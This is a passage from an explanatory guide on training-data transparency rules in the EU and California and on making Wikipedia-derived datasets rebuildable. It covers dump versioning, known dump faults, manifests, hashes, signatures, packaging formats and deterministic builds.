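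A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its kind (text, say) used to train the model. At most 33 datasets of each kind can exceed that limit. A company that used fifty public text datasets of equal size would not have to name any of them, since each would make up only 2%. The form forbids splitting a dataset to get under the limit, but that rule doesn't cover datasets that were separate to begin with.

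Companies give the total amount of text in one of three bands, or state an approximate size in another unit. The middle band runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), a 10,000-fold range. Companies don't have to reveal how much of the total came from each source.

If a company trained a model on a ready-made copy of Wikipedia that counted as large, it would have to give a name and a link, but not the date of the dump. If it scraped the site itself, Wikipedia's domain name would probably appear in its list, and the summary would give the months in which it scraped the web. In either case, an outsider would learn that the model was trained on Wikipedia but not on which revisions of which pages, so they couldn't rebuild the training data.

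The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) deliberately does not require details of individual works, which the Commission reasons would go beyond a "summary". The Commission calls the form a minimal baseline, and companies may publish more. They must also give the regulator fuller technical documentation if it asks, but that documentation stays confidential.

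### Early summaries and first enforcement

Companies have had to publish summaries for new models since 2 August 2025, and have until 2 August 2027 to publish them for older ones. They may leave gaps in the summaries for older models where the information no longer exists or would be unreasonably hard to recover, if they explain why.

In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for public summaries of training content and found four (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). These came from Hugging Face, the image-generation company Bria, the Polish open project SpeakLeash and a Swiss public research initiative. They found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They also assessed a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 model, though it was unclear whether Microsoft meant it as the required summary.

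Blankvoort and colleagues scored the five documents against 242 criteria, weighted by importance. The Swiss summary, for a family of models called Apertus, did best, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's summary scored 33% and 25%. Microsoft answered the question of whether it had used public data by stating that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

The scores measure how well a company filled in the form, not how much it revealed. Bria got 95% for usefulness, but it trained its model only on licensed data, about which companies have to disclose very little. Someone trying to reconstruct that data would learn almost nothing from Bria's summary.

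Blankvoort and colleagues also criticise the form itself. It relies so much on free text that companies answered the same questions in quite different ways, which makes the answers hard to compare. Companies also have no common place to publish the summaries, so finding them took a lot of searching.

Until August 2026 the EU could not punish a company that published nothing. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission's new powers took effect on 2 August. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to the European market and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for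 information on 24 August. The Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, describes criticism in Europe of the slow pace and the resourcing of enforcement.

The AI Office can check whether a company has filled in the form correctly, but it won't go through the training data work by work. It could therefore catch a blank section much more easily than a plausible but false answer.

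### California's AB 2013

California passed a training data law, AB 2013, in 2024. Since 1 January 2026, it has required developers of generative AI that Californians can use to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets on their websites. The law covers systems released or substantially modified since the start of 2022, with exceptions for certain security, aviation and defence systems.

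The summary must cover the datasets' sources or owners, their approximate size, and whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information. Developers must also state whether they bought or licensed the data, when they collected it, when they first used it, and whether and why they cleaned or modified it. The details about processing and first use are closer to what someone rebuilding a dataset needs than most of the European form.

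California has no official form and no equivalent of the 3% rule or the list of domain names, so developers must decide how much detail a high-level summary needs. For the mountain table, "Wikipedia; fewer than ten records; collected in March 2026; units converted for consistency" would arguably be enough. A stranger with only that line would have to guess which snapshot the researcher used and which pages the program read, and could at best build a similar dataset.

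xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, sued to stop the law in December 2025. It argued that its choice of training data is a trade secret, which the state would in effect be taking without compensation, and that the law forces it to speak in violation of the First Amendment. It also objected that the law's wording is too vague. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to block the law while the case continued.

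### How much should companies have to disclose?

Trade secrecy is the most common argument against disclosing more. Companies compete partly on which data they choose, how they filter it and how much of each source they use, and a rival could copy these choices from a full manifest without paying for the experiments behind them. The European Commission largely accepts this argument. It left the mix of sources out of the form, and it requires the least detail about licensed data because the rightsholders already know about their own contracts.

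The argument for secrecy is much stronger for filters and proportions than for the names of sources. A company has little reason to hide that it trained on Wikipedia. It might have reason to hide its use of an unusual private archive, but the European form already lets companies describe such archives in general terms if their names aren't public.

A list of the works in a training set identifies copyright holders who might sue, so companies have a reason to keep it short. For the Commission, however, helping rightsholders to enforce their rights is one of the main purposes of the summary. People who think the companies' copying was lawful will expect a detailed list to lead to pointless lawsuits, while those who think it was unlawful will see the lack of one as a way of hiding the evidence. Their disagreement is about copyright law, so more argument about the right level of detail probably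 won't settle it.

Cost is a fair concern for small teams, and the lighter rule on domain names reflects it. But most of the summaries that Blankvoort and colleagues found came from small or open projects, while six of the best-funded developers had apparently published none. The small projects may have had less to hide, but even so, cost is unlikely to be what stopped the large companies from publishing.

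The argument for more detail is that the public is unlikely to catch a mistake or a lie in a summary. The owner of a small website outside the top 10% of domain names can't tell from the summary whether a company used their pages. The Commission recommends that companies tell owners who ask, but companies don't have to. Researchers have a similar problem. BookCorpus's inflated book count went uncorrected for years, until Bandy and Vincent obtained the files.

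Some of this conflict is avoidable, because checking a dataset doesn't always require making it public. A company could keep a complete manifest private and publish only its hash. The hash would reveal practically nothing about the data, but if a court or regulator later demanded the manifest, the company could not substitute a different one without being detected. None of the rules described here requires publishing a hash. A hash also wouldn't prove that the manifest was accurate to begin with. To check that, an inspector would have to rebuild at least part of the dataset.

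## Fixing the version of a source that keeps changing

To rebuild even part of a dataset, an outsider needs the source as it was when the dataset's makers collected it. A library may have the right edition of a printed encyclopedia, but Wikipedia has no editions. Its pages can change at any time, and so can the separate parts that its software combines to make each page. The way researchers collect the data determines how much of this they can fix to a particular version.

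### Five ways to take the data

Suppose the researcher with the mountain table could choose among five methods on 1 March. The choice would decide what the stranger gets in June:

| Where the heights came from | What the researcher publishes | What the stranger gets in June |
|---|---|---|
| Live pages | Four page titles | Mount Orrel and Keld Peak as before, Mount Tavin at 3,112 m, no Sarn Fell |
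| Particular revisions | Four revision numbers | Three original heights, no Sarn Fell |
| A dump | The file's name, date and hash | All four heights, if the file is still available |
| Rendered HTML | The file's name, date and hash | All four heights as readers saw them, if the file is still available |
| A private archive | A copy of the four pages | All four heights |

Reading live pages is the easiest method, whether in a browser or through an *API*, an interface that lets a program request pages. It always returns the newest text, which suits an app that has to be up to date. But it doesn't fix the version of the text, and the interface can change too. The Wikimedia Foundation planned to start phasing out one set of API addresses in July 2026, so programs that use them will eventually need rewriting.

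A list of revision numbers takes up almost no space and contains none of Wikipedia's text, so the researcher can share it freely. Anyone can use it to look up the exact source code of each page, unless an administrator has since deleted the page. This is probably the best choice for a few hundred pages, but it works badly for a whole encyclopedia because a program has to request the pages over the internet. Mitrevski, Piccardi and West (2020) estimate in *WikiHist.html* that turning one snapshot of the English Wikipedia into web pages through the API takes about five days at maximum speed.

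A dump covers a whole wiki, so the researcher doesn't have to know in advance which pages will matter. It also keeps pages that administrators later delete. But the main file of English articles is about 24 GB even compressed, which is a large download for a researcher who needs only four heights.

Wikipedia dumps usually contain pages as editors write them. Rendered HTML is the finished page that readers see, so researchers who have it don't need to run Wikipedia's own software to find out what a page looked like.

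With a private archive, the researcher keeps a copy of whatever the program read. Wikipedia's licence allows people to share the text if they credit it, so the researcher can publish the copy too, as Mitrevski and colleagues did with the dump they started from. This is the only method that doesn't depend on Wikimedia keeping anything. However, anyone rebuilding the dataset has to trust that the copy is genuine. They may be able to check a dump by comparing its hash with one that Wikimedia published, but there is no such check for a folder of saved web pages.

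### What a revision number leaves open

Wikipedia's editors write in a simple markup language called *wikitext*, which Wikipedia's software, MediaWiki, translates into HTML when someone requests a page. Much of the result comes from other pages. A *template*, such as the one behind an infobox, is wikitext stored on its own page, which editors can insert into any number of articles by naming it. A *module* serves the same purpose but is written in program code.

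The page for Keld Peak contains the line `elevation_ft = 9200` and no figure in metres. Suppose the infobox template calculates the metres each time someone requests the page, and in April an editor changes the template to round to the nearest ten. The March revision of Keld Peak would then display 2,800 metres instead of 2,804, even though nobody had edited the page and its revision number was the same. The researcher's program would still find 9,200 feet because it reads the wikitext, but someone who copied the metres from the screen would get a different table.

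Images and Wikidata values cause the same problem. A page refers to an image by its file name, and an editor can upload a new picture under the old name. If an infobox takes a height from Wikidata, the wikitext may not contain the number, and even an old revision will display Wikidata's current value.

Mitrevski and colleagues wanted to recover the English Wikipedia as readers had seen it at any time between January 2001 and March 2019. The surviving articles had 580 million revisions across 5.8 million pages. MediaWiki always uses the newest version of each template, even when it renders an old revision. So they added code that intercepts each request for a template or module and supplies the newest version that is older than the article revision. The work took four servers 42 days, cost 1,462 Swiss francs, and produced 7 terabytes of compressed HTML.

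Mitrevski and colleagues' reconstruction is still approximate. When an administrator deletes a template, its history disappears from later dumps, and articles that used it show raw wikitext or error messages where its output should be. One deleted module, HtmlBuilder, had added so many links to articles that its absence noticeably lowers the average number of links in the reconstructed pages for 2014 and 2015. If editors had deleted a template and then created it again under the same name, Mitrevski and colleagues used the oldest version they could find.

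Link colours were another problem because they depend on the date. Wikipedia shows a link in blue if the target article exists and in red if it doesn't. The released dataset shows every link in red and comes with a list of page creation dates, from which users can work out the right colour.

MediaWiki itself has also changed since 2001. To see whether this mattered, Mitrevski and colleagues compared copies of the same revisions that the Internet Archive had saved before and after software updates. They noticed no differences and used a single version of MediaWiki throughout. The comparison is good evidence that the pages looked the same, but it doesn't show that the HTML was identical byte for byte.

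A researcher who reads only Wikipedia's wikitext misses most of the links between articles. On 1 January 2019, the HTML of the English articles contained 475 million links to other articles, and only 171 million of these (36%) were also in the wikitext. Templates and modules had added most of the others, typically in infoboxes and in the panels of related links at the bottom of a page.

The missing links matter less to readers than their number suggests. In January 2019, only 1.3 million of the 18 million links that got more than ten clicks each were missing from the wikitext. By these figures, a link in the wikitext was more than 20 times as likely to get over ten clicks as one that a template or module had added. Mitrevski and colleagues argue that the two kinds are equally important for navigating Wikipedia, but they compared only links with more than ten clicks. The HTML is still the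 better source for studying how readers use Wikipedia, though wikitext is enough for a table of heights that editors typed in by hand.

### Ready-made HTML

Few researchers will want to repeat that work. In a request on Phabricator, Wikimedia's public issue tracker, researchers said they knew of no easy way to expand templates without installing all of MediaWiki, and asked for official HTML dumps. Wikimedia now offers these through its commercial service, Wikimedia Enterprise, to anyone with a free account.

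In 2023 and 2024 the HTML dumps were unreliable. Wikimedia Phabricator's *{Investigation} Different file sizes for dumps* lists the file for the English Wiktionary, Wikimedia's dictionary, at 13 GB on 1 July 2023 and 1.1 GB a month later. In May 2024 a user compared the HTML dump with the wikitext dump of the same date and found 1,883,645 pages missing and another 4,843 out of date, together nearly a quarter of the dictionary. Wikimedia's engineers fixed most of this in June, and in July the same user found only 57 missing pages and 176 old ones. Wikipedia's files had varied less in size, but in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Scraping enterprise dumps*, a developer found that the German Wikipedia's HTML dump included some pages more than once, each time with a different revision number.

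These faults made at least one dataset unusable. Wight (2023), in *[deprecated] Reference and map usage across Wikimedia wiki pages*, withdrew the files and warned people not to use them. Many of the HTML dumps used to build the dataset had been cut short, and pages appeared several times. Some records combined the wikitext of one version of an article with the HTML of another, so a single revision number would have been correct for only one of the two.

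### Why FactNet doesn't expand templates

FactNet's pointers must be exact to the character. Shen and colleagues chose not to expand templates because the results would be noisy and the positions unstable. One template often calls others, so the expanded text depends on many pages besides the article. An edit to any of them could shift the text by a few characters, and a pointer to characters 40 to 52 would then mark the wrong words.

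FactNet's program works on the wikitext. It reads the field names and values that editors typed into infoboxes, removes templates from the prose before splitting it into sentences, and goes through tables cell by cell. Each pointer gives a position within one revision of one page. Edits to other pages can't shift that position, as long as the person rebuilding the dataset uses the same parser and text-cleaning rules.

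FactNet therefore can't find facts that appear only after expansion, such as a height that an infobox takes from Wikidata. Missing such a value is probably harmless, because a value copied from Wikidata is not independent evidence for a Wikidata statement.

### How Wikimedia publishes dumps

Until January 2026, Wikimedia ran its main dumps twice a month. For each wiki, it published several large files of wikitext in XML, a common format for structured text. `pages-articles` had the current articles and templates, `pages-meta-current` had the current version of every page, including discussions, and the `pages-meta-history` files had every saved revision. Wikimedia also published copies of database tables in SQL format, such as the table of which pages belong to which categories.

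On 12 January 2026, staff decided on a new arrangement for the dumps, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026). A new XML export, produced by a different system, now covers current pages and full histories. The old files for those two purposes are *deprecated*, meaning users should stop relying on them. The articles file and the SQL tables continue, and everything comes out once a month.

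The staff announced this only after it had taken effect. When the run of 20 January failed to start, one user asked why, and another complained that the change had broken people's automated work, including their own. A member of staff agreed that an announcement should have come first. A third user's tool read all current pages from one combined file, but the new export comes only in separate pieces. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *SQL metadata files problem*, the owner of a bot that depends on the category tables suspended it, believing that those tables had stopped as well, when they had only become monthly.

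In January, Wikimedia staff had no plans to drop the articles file, but the Wikimedia downloads page now describes the older XML dumps as deprecated, with no exception listed. A researcher who builds a dataset from the articles file will probably have to change the program at some point.

The new export does have better checksums. The older dumps come with lists of MD5 and SHA-1 hashes, which are no longer safe against deliberate forgery. Wikimedia's *testwikidatawiki dump progress on 20240501* (2024), a typical status page, advises users to check their downloads against these lists. The lists grow while the dump is running, as a developer explains on Wikimedia Phabricator, so the "latest" folder may contain new hashes next to some of last month's files. The developer advised checking the date in every file name.

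According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025), the new export system uses SHA-256 and writes its list of files only after successfully exporting the whole wiki. The list's presence therefore shows that the export has finished, and a program can read the list to find out which files to download.

A finished export can still be missing pages. The new system reads from a separate table of page histories rather than directly from Wikipedia's own databases. According to Wikimedia Phabricator, this table needs a regular repair job to find missing or incorrect revisions. In February 2026, Wikimedia Phabricator's *MediaWiki content history dataset issues* listed several open problems with the table, including duplicate rows for the same revision and inconsistently formatted page titles. The list warned that these faults were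 reducing trust in the data and forcing researchers to double-check their results. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Missing reconciliation for MWCH*, a developer describes an English Wikipedia page that was absent from the table. The repair job had probably missed the page because the job started from records already in the table, and this page had none.

Wikimedia's engineers have discussed formal targets for the table. A draft in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Update MediaWiki Content History SLO draft for SRE review* would set a target for at least a certain percentage of revisions to be present for a certain percentage of the time, but both figures are still blank. Even a good target would allow a few gaps, and one gap could include all four mountains.

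The date on a dump is also inexact, because a large dump takes days to produce and editors keep working in the meantime. The guide *meta history* warns that the date of a large file is not the date of the last revision in it. One German Wiktionary dump dated 1 June 2024 contains a revision from the evening of 5 June, because the run had started late. If the dump of 1 March 2026 had been ten days late, the researcher's table might have had the new height for Mount Tavin. A Wikipedia dump and a Wikidata dump with the same date may also show the two projects on different days.

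In a dump, even old revisions carry the title their page had at the time of export, according to Community Data Science's documentation for a program that reads dumps. If an editor renamed Keld Peak, a later full-history dump would list the March revision under the new name too. Page numbers are therefore safer than titles for matching records from two dumps.

### Two faulty dumps

The dumps dated 20 May 2024 were missing the text of pages edited since the evening of 8 May, according to reports in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Corruption of article dumps in the dump from 20240520 in multiple languages*. The files still listed those pages, with their revision numbers and lengths. The French Wiktionary file had 199,315 blank entries, and the English Wikipedia's articles file was 18.0 GB, down from 20.6 GB at the start of the month. After users complained that the files were still online without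 a warning, Wikimedia deleted the XML files from the entire run.

Checksums could not have revealed this fault, because Wikimedia's own file was wrong. Anyone who had already built a dataset from that file would have needed to keep a private copy of it to rebuild the dataset.

In September 2025 the fault was in the *multistream* version of the English Wikipedia's articles file, which is compressed in separate pieces so that a program can unpack one article without unpacking all the others. OloffTheMeta (2025) reported the problem on 4 September in *20250901 enwiki dump is triple the normal size*. The file was 80.4 billion bytes, but a volunteer, Broken Viking, added up the 69 smaller files from which Wikimedia assembles it and got only 25.5 billion. The ordinary articles file also looked normal, at 24.4 billion bytes.

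The checksum files were wrong too. The list of MD5 hashes had shrunk from 124 KB in August to 476 bytes, enough for about five files, and the SHA-1 list had shrunk from 135 KB to 23 KB. Broken Viking guessed that 99% of users would not notice that the dump was too big.

A Wikimedia engineer began investigating on 12 September and found that the 69 smaller files were sound. The fault was in the last step, which appends them in turn to a temporary file. That step had run four times. The engineer suspected that it had run out of memory and crashed, leaving the temporary file behind, and that each new run had added to the leftovers instead of starting again. The file was about three times its proper size rather than four, presumably because some runs stopped partway. Broken Viking found a failure in the log at the 42nd of the smaller files.

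To repair the dump, the engineer deleted the oversized file and restarted the job. It did nothing because a status file still listed the job as done. The engineer changed that entry to "failed" and restarted the job, which then joined the pieces correctly. The new file replaced the old one on the public servers under the same name, apparently on 15 September. The engineer said the checksums were now correct too, "as far as I know", and planned a separate task to make the job safe to run more than once.

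Two different files have therefore had the name `enwiki-20250901-pages-articles-multistream.xml.bz2`. People who downloaded it in the first half of the month got 80 GB, and those who downloaded it later got about 25 GB. A program reading the first file might have crashed or gone through most articles about three times. If a dataset's makers had used that file and recorded only its name and date, someone rebuilding the dataset later would have downloaded the repaired file and got far fewer records, with no way of telling why.

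### What to record about the source

For a dump, the researcher should record the full file name, the date in it, the day of the download, the exact size in bytes and a hash. The name and date are enough to find the file. Checking the size is quick and needs no special software, and it was enough to expose the September fault. Only the hash can confirm that another copy is identical to the file the researcher used.

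The researcher should compute that hash from their own copy, just before the build. A hash from Wikimedia's list may be missing, as many were in September 2025, or may belong to a version that replaced the researcher's. Comparing the two is still worthwhile, because a difference can reveal a damaged download. To catch a fault like the one in May 2024, the researcher would also have to look inside the file, for example by counting pages without text and comparing the total with the previous month's.

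If the heights came from particular revisions instead of a dump, the four revision numbers are enough for a program that reads wikitext. For a program that reads the displayed page, the researcher would also need the revision number of every template and module involved and the state of Wikidata at the time, so saving the HTML is much simpler.

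## Writing the manifest

The dump's name, size and hash identify the file the researcher started from. To get the same table out of it, a stranger also needs to know which program the researcher ran, with what software and settings, and what came out at the end. A manifest lists all of this in one file that a program can read. Here is a complete one for the invented mountain table, where the words in capitals stand for values that the build program would fill in:

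```json
{
  "build_id": "mountain-heights-2026-03-01-build-1",
  "built": "2026-03-20",
  "inputs": [{
    "file": "enwiki-20260301-pages-articles.xml.bz2",
    "address": "ADDRESS OF THE DUMP",
    "snapshot_date": "2026-03-01",
    "downloaded": "2026-03-08",
    "bytes": "SIZE OF THE DUMP",
    "sha256": "HASH OF THE DUMP"
  }],
  "code": {
    "repository": "ADDRESS OF THE CODE",
    "commit": "COMMIT NUMBER",
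    "command": "python build.py --settings settings.json"
  },
  "environment": {
    "image": "mountain-builder:1.0",
    "digest": "HASH OF THE IMAGE"
  },
  "rules": [
    { "file": "height_fields.csv", "sha256": "HASH OF THIS FILE" },
    { "file": "units.json", "sha256": "HASH OF THIS FILE" },
    { "file": "settings.json", "sha256": "HASH OF THIS FILE" }
  ],
  "schema": {
    "file": "schema.json",
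    "version": "1.0.0",
    "sha256": "HASH OF THIS FILE"
  },
  "outputs": [{
    "file": "heights.csv",
    "records": 4,
    "bytes": 82,
    "sha256": "HASH OF THE TABLE"
  }]
}
```

### What each field prevents

With the dump's address, the stranger doesn't have to guess which of Wikimedia's files for 1 March the researcher used. When the address eventually stops working, the stranger can use the hash to identify a copy from somewhere else. The hash also shows whether a file has been replaced by another with the same name, such as the repaired English Wikipedia dump of September 2025. If the hashes differ, the download date may show which version the researcher had.

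The list of inputs has to cover everything the program reads, and it is easy to miss something. If the program took the mountains' names from live Wikidata, for example, the names could change between builds even though every listed input stayed the same. *package v1*, a reference for a format that records software builds, describes a similar case in which a build script downloads a second script, which then downloads an archive. The record should list both downloads, but under the format its completeness is only "best effort". Running the build offline is a good test, because a program that needs to download something unlisted will usually fail.

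The *commit number* identifies the version of the code. Most programmers keep their code in Git, a system that saves successive versions and computes a number for each from its contents and history. Suppose the researcher changes the program in April to keep one decimal place. A stranger who downloads the newest code in June would get 2,804.2 metres for Keld Peak instead of 2,804. With the commit number, the stranger can download the version the researcher used, if the researcher saved every change to Git before running the build. The command matters too, because the same program can behave differently with different options.

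The same code can give different results with different supporting software. A *container image* packages a program with the operating-system files, programming language and libraries it needs. Images have readable names, such as `mountain-builder:1.0`, but their makers can put a new image under an old name. The manifest therefore also gives the image's *digest*, a hash of the image. Docker, a widely used container tool, includes these digests in its build records so that users can tell whether an image has changed since the build.

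T-REx, a 2018 dataset that matches Wikidata statements to sentences in the English Wikipedia, shows why a dataset may need a fixed software environment. According to Shen and colleagues, it depends on how older language-processing libraries split text into sentences and words. Newer tools often split the text differently, which shifts the word numbering, so the dataset's matches no longer point to the right places.

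The *rule files* here include a table of units and a list of the infobox fields that contain heights. If they are in the same repository as the code, the commit number already identifies their version. Separate hashes are still useful for comparing two builds, because they show whether the units or the list of fields changed. These hashes are essential when the makers distribute the rules separately from the code.

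A *schema version* prevents a program from misreading the output. In the FactNet paper, for example, the field that identifies each Wikidata statement is `statement_id`. On the dataset's Hugging Face page, OpenBMB's *FactStatement Dataset*, the corresponding field is `core_id`. If the page is correct, a program written from the paper would look for the wrong column name. This may be a harmless renaming, but the page has no schema version to show whether anything else changed.

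Finally, the output hash lets the stranger check the result, and if it differs, the record count and file size can help find the cause. Three records instead of four would suggest a missing page or a rule that rejected one. With a header line and four rows, `heights.csv` takes up 82 bytes. A program that used Windows line endings would add one byte to each of the five lines, so a file with four records and 87 bytes would suggest that line endings caused the difference.

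The build program should write the manifest itself, since people forget things and make mistakes when copying hashes. It should compute the input hashes before it starts and the output hashes after it finishes. It can't put the manifest's own hash inside the manifest, because adding the hash would change the file. The researcher can publish that hash in the datasheet or a paper instead, so that readers can use it to check the manifest and then use the manifest to check every file whose hash it contains. Someone who rebuilds the dataset should compare the output hashes rather than the manifest hashes, because a different build date changes the manifest's hash even if the table is identical.

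### FactNet's manifest

Shen and colleagues describe a manifest for FactNet with nearly all of these fields. It records the address, timestamp and SHA-256 hash of the Wikidata dump and every relevant Wikipedia dump. FactNet covers 316 editions of Wikipedia, so the manifest must list at least 317 dumps. It also contains the commit number of the build program and the digest of its container image. The image fixes the version of the library that standardises accented letters, because a different version could shift the position of a piece of text.

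The manifest includes hashes of three sets of rules: the policy for treating statements as equivalent, the file that defines relations between facts, and the *language packs*, which specify how to split text in each language into sentences. The language pack's hash also appears in each record that links a statement to a place in Wikipedia. If a few Welsh records came out differently in a rebuild, the rebuilder could use that hash to check whether they had used the right Welsh rules. The optional text pack has a hash for each extract, which would help narrow down the cause further.

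The manifest lists the output's schema version and a hash for every data file. The fields that Shen and colleagues describe do not include record counts. The totals in their paper are rounded, so someone whose rebuilt copy was missing a million of the 3.01 billion links to Wikipedia could not tell from the published total.

FactNet's *build identifier* is more important than it looks. For most record types, the program computes each record's own identifier like this, where ‖ means joining pieces of text:

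identifier = SHA-1(record type ‖ build identifier ‖ contents)

(The real formula also puts a separator character between the pieces.) If a rebuilder used a different build identifier, all those records would get new identifiers, even if their facts were identical. The program also uses the identifiers to distribute records among files and sort them, so the files' hashes would almost certainly change. The formula for distributing the records starts from a fixed number, or *seed*, which a rebuilder would also need. Shen and colleagues don't list the seed as a field of the manifest, but it may be in the program's code or settings.

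Shen and colleagues say they release the build manifests along with the schemas and rules. The code is on GitHub and the data on Hugging Face, under the account of OpenBMB, a group that publishes open AI models and data. On 28 May 2026, the page for FactNet's Wikidata statements didn't mention a manifest or give the dump date or any file hashes. An OpenBMB version of the same page from 28 April lacked them too. The manifest may still be among the data files or in the code repository. Anyone planning a rebuild should look for it there, or ask for it, before downloading hundreds of gigabytes. The paper gives the date of the dumps, but not their hashes, the commit number or the image digest.

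The release has also changed since the paper came out in February. The Hugging Face profile of the paper's first author, *Yingli Shen*, shows updates to three other FactNet datasets in early May 2026. These updates may have only corrected the descriptions, but a user with an April copy can't assume that it matches a June one. Hugging Face gives each update a commit number, shown beside the files, as on a page of OpenBMB's *factnet-bench*. That number identifies a version of the finished data, but not the dumps or software used to build it.

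A list of file hashes takes up little space. On 8 September 2026, Hugging Face's file list for FACTPROP, another dataset of facts, included a `SHA256SUMS` file of just over a kilobyte.

### What a matching hash proves

If the SHA-256 hash of the stranger's `heights.csv` matches the one in the manifest, the match shows only that the file contains the same bytes as the researcher's.

The bytes may be wrong, as they were in Wikimedia's dumps of 20 May 2024. The data may also be incomplete. If the researcher's program skipped every page with two infoboxes, it would leave those pages out of the table every time it ran.

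A hash doesn't show whether anyone may share the file. A copy of a Wikipedia article has the same hash whether or not its folder includes proper credit, but sharing it without credit could break Wikipedia's licence. A hash also doesn't keep the file available, because nobody can reconstruct 24 GB of articles from 64 characters.

Matching every hash in a manifest doesn't prove that the listed inputs produced the listed outputs. The researcher could have corrected a height by hand after the build, before hashing the table. The dump, the code and the table would all pass the check, and only a rebuild would reveal the edit.

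### Formats for packages and build records

The researcher could invent a manifest format, as in the example, but other people's software can read an established one. The main established formats were designed for different purposes, and none requires every field needed to rebuild a dataset.

| Format | Hashes of files | Description of columns | Account of the build |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagIt | Required | No | No |
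| Frictionless Data Package | Optional | Detailed | Names of sources only |
| RO-Crate | Optional | General | Optional |
| W3C PROV | No standard field | No | Yes |
| SLSA record in an in-toto statement | Required for outputs | No | Yes |

*BagIt* is a format for moving and storing files safely. Dublin Core's *BagIt File Packaging Format* traces it to the Library of Congress and the California Digital Library. Under the 2018 standard by Kunze and colleagues, a "bag" is a folder with the files in a subfolder called `data` and a list of their hashes beside it. A bag is *complete* if all the listed files are there and *valid* if their hashes also match. A bag can also list files to download instead of containing them, so the researcher could send the four-row table and give only the address, size and hash of the dump.

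In BagIt, the list of hashes is called a "payload manifest", which can cause confusion. According to Dal Libraries' *BagIt File Packaging Format*, the list is for checking that files have arrived intact and stayed the same. It doesn't show which program made the files, so a dataset can have a flawless BagIt manifest and still be impossible to rebuild.

A *Frictionless Data Package* is better at describing tables. Its description file can specify that `height_m` must be a whole number greater than zero, so a program would reject "2,804 m". It overlaps a good deal with Croissant and has the same weakness for a rebuild. It can list Wikipedia as a source but has no standard field for the commit number or container image.

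The World Wide Web Consortium published *PROV* in 2013, and Croissant uses it to record where data came from. PROV's three basic types are *entities* (such as files), *activities* (such as a build) and *agents* (such as a person or a program). For the mountain table, a PROV record would show that the build used the dump and generated `heights.csv`, and that the researcher was responsible for it. This explains how the files are related, but PROV allows an entity to be as vague as "Wikipedia".

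*RO-Crate* packages research files with a description of the people, licences and software behind them. It can also describe a build as an action, with the dump as its object, the program as its instrument and the table as its result. It is probably the best of the five formats for a research dataset, because one description can cover both the files and the build. But a crate is still valid if the researcher leaves out the action.

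SLSA, a framework for software security, has the most exact format for the build itself. Its record has separate fields for the type of build, the settings, the inputs (`resolvedDependencies`) and the service that ran the build. VirtusLab's *Build Provenance and Attestations* explains that an *in-toto* statement attaches this record to the hashes of the finished files. VirtusLab also warns that no single system has all the information. The build tool has the details of the work, the file store has the hashes, and the service that started the build has the origin of the code. Dataset makers will have much the same problem, particularly if they download the dump on one computer and process it on another.

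### What a signature adds

Anyone who can replace a dataset on a server can usually replace the manifest next to it, and then the new hashes will match the new files. A digital signature makes this forgery much harder. The researcher uses a program to compute the signature from the manifest and a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An intruder could still change the dataset and the manifest, but couldn't sign the new manifest without the secret key. Anyone checking the signature has to get the public key from somewhere the intruder doesn't control, such as the researcher's page at a university.

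A valid signature is evidence that the key holder vouched for the manifest, but it doesn't show that the manifest is true. If the researcher builds the table on a laptop, corrects a height by hand and signs the result, the signature will still be valid.

An SLSA record can provide stronger evidence because the service that ran the build can sign it. The researcher then can't quietly edit the table between the build and the signature. The signature identifies only the service, so a stranger still has to connect the build to the researcher. SignPath, a company that signs software, notes that SLSA records don't explicitly name a publisher. For open-source projects, it suggests checking that the record contains the expected code address and build definition.

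The stranger also has to trust the service to have recorded the build faithfully. An earlier version of the SLSA specification states that "there is no option but to trust the builder." For a large dataset built on a university's own servers, the makers and the builder may well be the same people, and a signature would prove little beyond authorship. Shen and colleagues don't mention a signature in their description of FactNet's manifest.

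## Making the same inputs give the same output

Even if the stranger has the right dump, code, container image and rule files, and every hash matches the manifest, the program may write a different table. Its output can depend on things the researcher never thought of as inputs, such as the time of day or the order in which tasks finish. Unless the program is deterministic, the stranger can't tell whether a mismatch in the table's hash comes from a difference in the setup or from ordinary variation between runs.

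Software developers have worked on this problem for years, many of them through the Reproducible Builds project, and their record with Debian, a free operating system made up of tens of thousands of packages, is encouraging. In Reproducible Builds' tests of the next version, Debian 14, on the most common type of PC processor, 36,285 of 37,679 packages (96.3%) came out identical, 761 (2.0%) came out different, and most of the others failed to build. Reproducible Builds (2026) also describes reproduce.debian.net, a newer service that tries to rebuild the packages Debian actually distributes. *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing* (Borisov, 2026) reports that a package that isn't reproducible can no longer enter "testing", the collection that becomes the next version.

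### Common causes and their remedies

Most of the causes that developers have found in software can also affect a dataset:

| Cause | What could go wrong with the mountain table | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel processing | Four processes read one page each and finish in a different order, so the rows change places | Sort the rows by page number before writing them |
| Ties | A page has two infoboxes with different heights, and the program keeps whichever it reaches first | Choose by a fixed rule that ends with something unique, such as position on the page |
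| Random choices | A random sample contains different mountains | Record the seed and the software version |
| Locale (a computer's language and region settings) | The names sort differently in Estonia | Set the same locale for every build |
| Time zone | An edit at 23:30 on 9 March in London has the date 10 March in Berlin | Use Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) |
| The clock | The file contains the time of the build | Leave the time out, or supply a fixed one |
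| Unicode | Two pages store the letter "é" differently | Convert all text to one form |
| Floating-point arithmetic | The mean height differs in its last decimal place | Add the numbers in a fixed order, or use whole numbers |
| Library updates | A height of 2,500.5 m rounds up in one version and down in another | Fix the version, for example with a container image |
| Compression | The zip file's hash changes although the table inside is the same | Remove dates and user names from the archive |

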